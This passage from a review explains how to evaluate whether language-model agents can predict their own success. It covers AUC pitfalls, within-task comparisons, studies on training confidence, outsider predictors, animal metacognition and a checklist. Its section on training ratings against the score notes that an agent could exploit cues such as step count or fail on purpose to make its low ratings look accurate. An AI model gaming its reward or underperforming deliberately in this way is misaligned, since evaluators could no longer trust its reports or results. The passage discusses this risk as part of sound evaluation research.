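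An agent may also fail because it has misread its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by reading a model's internal activations as it moved through a grid towards a goal. They recovered a rough map from the activations, showing the model's own position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that looks wrong on the real grid may therefore be reasonable given the model's internal map.

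In the same experiments, some grids contained a key that served no purpose. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A teacher that saw only the final position would have had almost no sign of this distraction.

### Can anyone say objectively what an agent's goal is?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that all such measures depend on how the researcher chooses to describe goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food, and a single run fits all three. In a grid with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so an observer can't distinguish a mouse searching for it from one wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model of the agent fits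 its behaviour and can't reveal an objective property of the agent.

Looking inside an agent may not reveal which goal it is pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against internal methods, because reading raw weights is much harder than reading activations while a model works, as Arghal and colleagues did. But decoding a goal's location from a model's activations shows only that the model represents that location, and a model could also represent a place it was trying to avoid.

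Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear. The decoy test avoids part of the problem because the experimenter assigns the goal and lists the alternatives, so the teacher only has to judge which candidate fits best. The experimenter must still decide how precisely to describe the goal, and does so by choosing the decoys. If the goal is a piece of cheddar and the decoys are all empty corners, a right guess can't show whether the mouse was after cheddar or would have taken any food. Adding a decoy with bread would help distinguish the two.

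## When a high area under the curve misleads, and how to check

An AUC well above 0.5 shows that an agent rates its successes higher than its failures, but not how it tells them apart. The agent may have noticed that its attempt was going wrong, or only that the task looked hard, or that many steps had gone by. A more able agent also tends to get a higher type-2 AUC without being any better at judging itself. A researcher can look for evidence of most of these explanations in data already collected.

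### Easy and hard tasks in one pool

Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and completes 90 of them, then attempts 100 hard tasks and completes 10. It states a 0.9 chance of success on every easy task and 0.1 on every hard one. Of its 100 successes, 90 are on easy tasks, and of its 100 failures, 90 are on hard ones. A random success therefore has a higher rating than a random failure with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within the easy tasks or the hard tasks alone, every rating is the same, so the AUC is 0.50.

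A calibration test would not reveal this, because the agent is perfectly calibrated. The pooled AUC is also higher when the tasks vary more in difficulty, even if the agent's self-knowledge is the same. If the success rates were 70% and 30% and the agent stated those figures, its AUC would be 0.70, although it would sort the tasks just as well as before.

Ranking tasks is still useful. Someone who gives this agent only the tasks it rates at 0.9 will see it succeed 90% of the time instead of 50%. But once the work is done, the ratings don't show which 10 of the 100 easy tasks failed. If the agent tries a hard task ten times and succeeds once, the ratings don't show which attempt worked either.

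Evaluators can check a high AUC by running each task several times and computing a within-task AUC, which compares successes and failures only on the same task. This works for ratings given during or after an attempt. Before an attempt, the agent sees the same thing every time, so its ratings can differ only by chance and the within-task AUC should be about 0.5. For those forecasts, evaluators learn more by asking whether an outsider could have made them.

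### Long attempts and the step counter

Ratings given at every step of a long task can also inflate the AUC, because late steps come mostly from failures. An agent that solves a task stops, while one that is lost often continues until it runs out of steps. Suppose a successful attempt takes 5 steps and a failed one takes 30, and the agent's confidence starts at the same level and falls by one point per step in both. Comparing every step of one with every step of the other gives an AUC of 0.92, even though the ratings were identical over the first 5 steps.

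Ashutosh Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* defines four AUCs that separate these effects. Each step gets the same label as the attempt it belongs to.

| AUC | What it compares | What can raise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Task difficulty, step number, foresight about the attempt |
| Between-task | The same steps, with each rating replaced by its task's average | Task difficulty |
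| Within-task | Steps of successes and failures on the same task | Step number, foresight about the attempt |
| Depth-matched within-task | The same step number in successes and failures on the same task | Foresight about the attempt |

The within-task AUC is an average over tasks the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, because it compares successes with failures on the same task.

Hathidara trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to state at each step how likely the attempt was to succeed. The main reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for an eventual success and 0 for a failure. The model worked in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The first experiments used recorded attempts and gave these pooled AUCs:

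| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

In two of the three environments, a predictor that knew only the step number and the length of the model's output beat the trained confidence. Training still added information beyond those two numbers. After removing the part they could predict, the trained confidence had AUCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained confidence was near 0.5 in all three. The WebShop result is the least certain because it rests on about 20 successes.

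The recordings had only one attempt per game, so they couldn't provide a within-task AUC. Hathidara therefore also trained the agent on live attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward, and tested it on 128 new tasks:

| AUC | Untrained | Four trained versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742 to 0.799 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
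| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

Over all steps, the step number alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, higher than the agent's confidence did before or after training. Over the first three steps, the step number scored 0.50, so it can't explain the improvement in those steps.

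### What the training improved

The clearest gain was at the first step. In a separate check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's most likely response there was exactly 0.50 every time. After training, its first rating was somewhat predictive of which tasks it would complete, even though it had not yet seen the result of any action. About 20% of all early steps came from successful attempts. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, that share rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after. Training the agent only to write its confidence in the right format did not produce these gains. None of the four versions reduced the agent's success rate by much.

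Calibration also seemed to improve a great deal, mostly because the agent learned that success was rare. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent lowered its average confidence from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Its average squared error fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, about what it would have scored by stating the overall success rate at every step.

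The agent did not get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one. Hathidara had chosen in advance to use the within-task AUC over the first three steps as the main test, and no version passed it. On tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training, this AUC fell slightly in all four versions, though not significantly. Only 7 to 13 tasks qualified for each comparison, so the test could have missed a moderate gain.

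Even the improvement in ranking tasks was limited. The between-task AUC rose in all four versions, but only one of the increases was significant. Attempting only the half of tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of 35% to 36%, no better than before training. The agent recognized hard tasks earlier, which could save some steps, but someone choosing tasks after the first few steps would have gained almost nothing.

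In TextWorld, training significantly raised the within-task AUC over the first three steps, by 0.07 on tasks with mixed outcomes both before and after training. But the trained agent's within-task AUC over those steps was only 0.506, up from 0.476. This rise from slightly below chance to about chance is little evidence of foresight, and an agent trained only on the format scored higher, at 0.517.

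### Does the agent know more about itself than an outsider?

An outsider who sees only the task can often predict whether an agent will succeed. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built such a predictor for coding agents using item response theory, which exam designers use to relate students to questions. Each agent has an ability and each task a difficulty, and

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

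To estimate the difficulty of a task no agent had tried, a language model graded it on features such as the complexity of the required fix. A regression fitted to earlier results then converted the grades into a difficulty estimate. On four sets of coding tasks, the predictor had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.79 using only the problem statement. Adding information from the project's files, the tests and a reference solution raised the AUCs to between 0.75 and 0.85.

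On SWE-bench Pro, the predictor built by Ge and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.72 using the problem statement. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, three agents forecast their own success on tasks from the same set with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the predictor judged the agents better than the agents judged themselves. Ge and colleagues pooled the results of many agents, so their AUC partly reflects differences in success rate between strong and weak agents. Predicting each agent's average success rate on every task scored 0.66 to 0.73. The predictor had also been trained on results from other tasks in the same set, which the agents had not seen.

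A fair comparison computes both AUCs on the same trials from a single agent. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, came close. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six sets covering facts, law, maths and scientific code. For one or two models per set, they asked this 20 times per question and used the share of "yes" answers as the confidence rating. They compared that rating with a consensus, the share of all the models that said "yes" when asked once.

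The consensus predicted success better than the model's own rating in six of seven cases, and the two were practically equal in the seventh. On general-knowledge questions, the consensus predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Haiku's own rating. A simple classifier that saw only the wording of the question clearly beat the model's own rating on legal questions (0.66 against 0.47), but roughly matched it in two cases and did worse in four.

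Moran and Whiting also found that when two models disagreed about whether they could succeed on a question, the more confident one was hardly more likely to succeed. On factual questions, the models seemed to share a sense of what was hard and to differ mainly in how readily they said "yes", which in signal detection terms is a difference in criterion. Maths was an apparent exception, but there, models trained for reasoning were often solving the problem before they reported their confidence.

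This is good evidence that much of a model's apparent self-knowledge is knowledge of difficulty in general, but some of it may still be private. Averaging many models' judgments removes noise, so the consensus could be more accurate than a model's own rating even if each model knew a little about itself that the others didn't. A stricter test would be to add the model's own rating to the consensus and see whether the prediction improves.

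Another test is to have two models predict each other's success as well as their own. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to do this from the question alone, and neither had a clear advantage in predicting itself. The main accuracy figures, 77.6% and 78.2%, are hard to interpret because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for Llama would have been about as accurate. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. Qwen knew more of the material, an advantage that doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

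An external predictor that reads a model's answer can judge whether it is correct much better than the model's own confidence does. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the past results of eight models, and it predicted Gemma3-27B's correctness with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for Gemma's own P(True). *Pinocchio* (2026) reports 0.88 for a small external predictor and 0.65 for stated confidence. The predictor also ranked right answers above wrong ones on 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, so it was using more than the difficulty of the question. But the answers came from different models, so it may have partly learned to recognize the style of the stronger ones.

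An outsider trained on thousands of labelled results has an advantage over a model that has not been given its own record. If the outsider predicts the model's results more accurately, the model's report is not the best available guide, but the model may still have self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues did find a small advantage for self-prediction, and Moran and Whiting cite work by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than outside observers.

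Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, suggest subtracting the outsider's score:

self-knowledge ≈ score using everything − score using the question alone

The question alone provides several cues to whether a model will answer correctly. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, the subject helps predict whether it will be right, and a model that guesses on a question with two options will be right half the time. If the full score is an AUC of 0.80 and these cues alone give 0.74, only 0.06 is left for self-knowledge. This subtraction assumes that the cues and self-knowledge provide separate information that adds up. If a model can sense its own ignorance of history, and history questions also look hard to an outsider, the subtraction counts all of the overlap as information from the question.

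### The same dispute about animals

Animal researchers face the same problem. Hampton's monkeys did better on memory tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, but an animal could get the same result by declining tests whenever an external cue indicated they were hard.

In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to remember which of two images in a series came first. When more images had come between the two, the monkeys were more accurate and declined fewer tests. The researchers conclude that the monkeys could introspect about their memory. But a monkey might have learned to decline when two images seemed close together in the series. The monkeys' overall advantage on chosen tests doesn't rule this out, because declining closely spaced pairs would also produce that advantage. Comparing chosen and forced tests with the same spacing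 would be equivalent to a within-task AUC.

Animal researchers also use generalization tests, in which the animal meets a new kind of difficulty. For example, monkeys also declined when they had seen no picture, which a habit of declining after long delays can't explain. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* notes that most studies let the animal decline while it can see the test items, so it can react to them directly. Asking before or after the test avoids this.

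The choice can depend on motives as well as knowledge. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* found that monkeys sometimes checked where food was even when they already remembered, and that some checked less when looking took more effort or more when the food was better. The review *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the mechanisms behind such behaviour as actively disputed. Decades of careful experiments on monkeys have not resolved the dispute, so a single AUC is unlikely to show which mechanism is behind an agent's choices.

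### Answer length

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length can bias both the success label and the confidence rating. Suppose an agent gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, gets 70 of each right, and is more confident in the short ones. Its confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so the true AUC is 0.50. If the scorer wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, 70 short answers but only 35 long ones are marked correct, and the measured AUC rises to 0.68.

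*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the AUC can depend on the method used to label answers as correct. It tested confidence measures on two small models, first with labels from ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and then with labels from a model judge. For Mistral on one set of questions, the AUC of a measure based on token probabilities fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's. That is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower figure. For Llama on trivia questions, the AUC of the same measure rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

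In another experiment, repeating the text of each answer added no information but raised the AUC under ROUGE labels from 0.85 to as much as 0.96.

Length may still be a real sign of whether an answer is correct. When a model judge supplied the labels, wrong answers tended to be longer, and the average length of ten answers had an AUC of about 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, not far below much more complex measures. But Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last when model judges supplied the labels, so its value seems to depend on the models and questions.

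A model judge can still mislabel answers if its instructions are wrong. Suppose the reference answer to a question about *Hamlet* is "Shakespeare", and a model replies "Shakespeare, in about 1600". A judge told to reject anything the reference doesn't support will mark this wrong, although it is true. Long answers contain more additions, so this mistake is more likely with them. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human labels for 900 answers. For most combinations of judge and model, telling the judge to reject only contradictions and false claims brought its labels closer to the human ones.

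The simplest check is to use answer length alone as the confidence rating and compute its AUC. If that AUC is close to the agent's, the next step is to compare only answers of similar length. A person should also check samples of short and long answers separately to see whether the scorer's errors differ between them.

### Rare failures

When failures are rare, a high and precise AUC can give a poor idea of how useful the ratings are. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks out of 1,000 and its AUC is 0.90. In the equal-variance model, a criterion that catches 16 of the failures also flags about 160 of the successes. Someone who checks every flagged task will find that only 9% are failures. With 500 failures and the same AUC and criterion, 83% of the flagged tasks would be failures.

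Errors in the answer key also distort the AUC more when there are few real failures. If the agent has 20 real failures and the key marks 10 correct answers as wrong, a third of the recorded failures are false. A true AUC of 0.95 would then be measured as about 0.80, assuming the agent rated those 10 answers like its other successes. With only 30 recorded failures, checking them all by hand takes little time.

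Meyer and colleagues did this for their trivia questions before computing the AUCs. One model had nine remaining errors, and for four of them it gave the same wrong answer in all three further attempts. Nine errors are too few to tell how common such repeated mistakes are.

Rare successes can also make a high AUC misleading. In Hathidara's live WebShop test, the agent succeeded in less than 2% of attempts. The pooled AUC was 0.83 before training and 0.88 after, but only two or three tasks had both a success and a failure. Those figures therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the agent could tell a good attempt from a bad one on the same task.

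### New kinds of task

Ratings that depend on the features of one set of tasks may fail on another. When Ge and colleagues tested their predictor on new tasks from sets it had been trained on, the version that combined all its inputs had an AUC of 0.76 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.79 on GSO, a set of tasks about making software faster. When it was trained without any results from the set being tested, its AUC fell to 0.67 and 0.72. Part of the drop came from having less information about the agents, since the AUC from average success rates alone also fell, from 0.66 to 0.57 on SWE-bench Pro.

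Ratings may still separate successes from failures on a new task even when the probabilities are no longer accurate. Xiao and colleagues found that their general predictor had a higher AUC on a new set of questions than a predictor trained on that set, but was less well calibrated until they adjusted it using 5% of the new results. An acceptable AUC on new tasks therefore doesn't justify keeping the old threshold.

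Splitting one set of tasks at random doesn't test for this, because the new tasks share the subjects, formats and quirks of the old ones. It is better to hold out a whole project, subject or type of tool, and to set the threshold before looking at the results.

### Ratings trained on the score

Developers can train an agent to raise its AUC directly. One of Hathidara's rewards nearly did this by giving a higher score when confidence on a success was above the recent average for failures, or when confidence on a failure was below the recent average for successes. On recorded WebShop attempts, this reward gave an AUC of 0.845. Five other rewards, most of which compared confidence with the outcome directly, gave AUCs between 0.820 and 0.882, and the differences could be due to chance.

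Rewarding the AUC therefore had no visible advantage there, and it has two risks. First, the reward depends on the order of the ratings, so they don't have to be accurate as probabilities. Second, if the reward pools all tasks and steps, the agent can increase it by using any cue that separates successes from failures, including difficulty, length and the step number, and may learn whichever cue is easiest.

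The agent could also fail on purpose to make its low ratings more accurate. ESMA's points for right answers were meant to prevent this. If it happened, AUC would rise while the success rate fell. Hathidara's live ALFWorld agents didn't show this pattern. They succeeded on 20% of attempts before training and 19% to 20% after. Researchers can also judge the trained agent by a measure they chose in advance and left out of its reward, as Hathidara did with the within-task AUC.

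### A checklist

The checks below start with problems that would undermine all the later ones.

1. **State the decision.** Ratings for choosing tasks need to separate easy tasks from hard ones. Ratings for stopping, checking or submitting an attempt need to separate good attempts from bad ones on the same task.
2. **Check the labels.** Have a person review a sample of short and long answers, and every recorded failure if there are few.
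3. **Count the outcomes.** Report the successes, the failures and the tasks that have both. With six independent attempts, a task with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of showing both outcomes, while one with a 95% success rate has a 26% chance.
4. **Try the simple cues.** Compute the AUC of answer length, step number and subject on the same trials. If one of them matches the agent's rating, compare trials on which that cue is equal.
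5. **Compute the within-task AUC.** For ratings given at every step, match the step number too. Resample whole tasks to get the interval.
6. **Bring in an outsider.** Have another model, or a predictor trained on past results, rate the same trials. Then test whether adding the agent's own rating improves the prediction.
7. **Change the tasks.** Repeat the test on a kind of task that played no part in training the agent or choosing the prompt, with the threshold already fixed.
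8. **Look for effects of training.** Compare success rates before and after, and compare the agent's calibration with that of a constant rating equal to its average success rate.
9. **Work out the consequences.** At the threshold and success rate expected in use, calculate how many failures the user would accept and how many successes they would check or reject for nothing.
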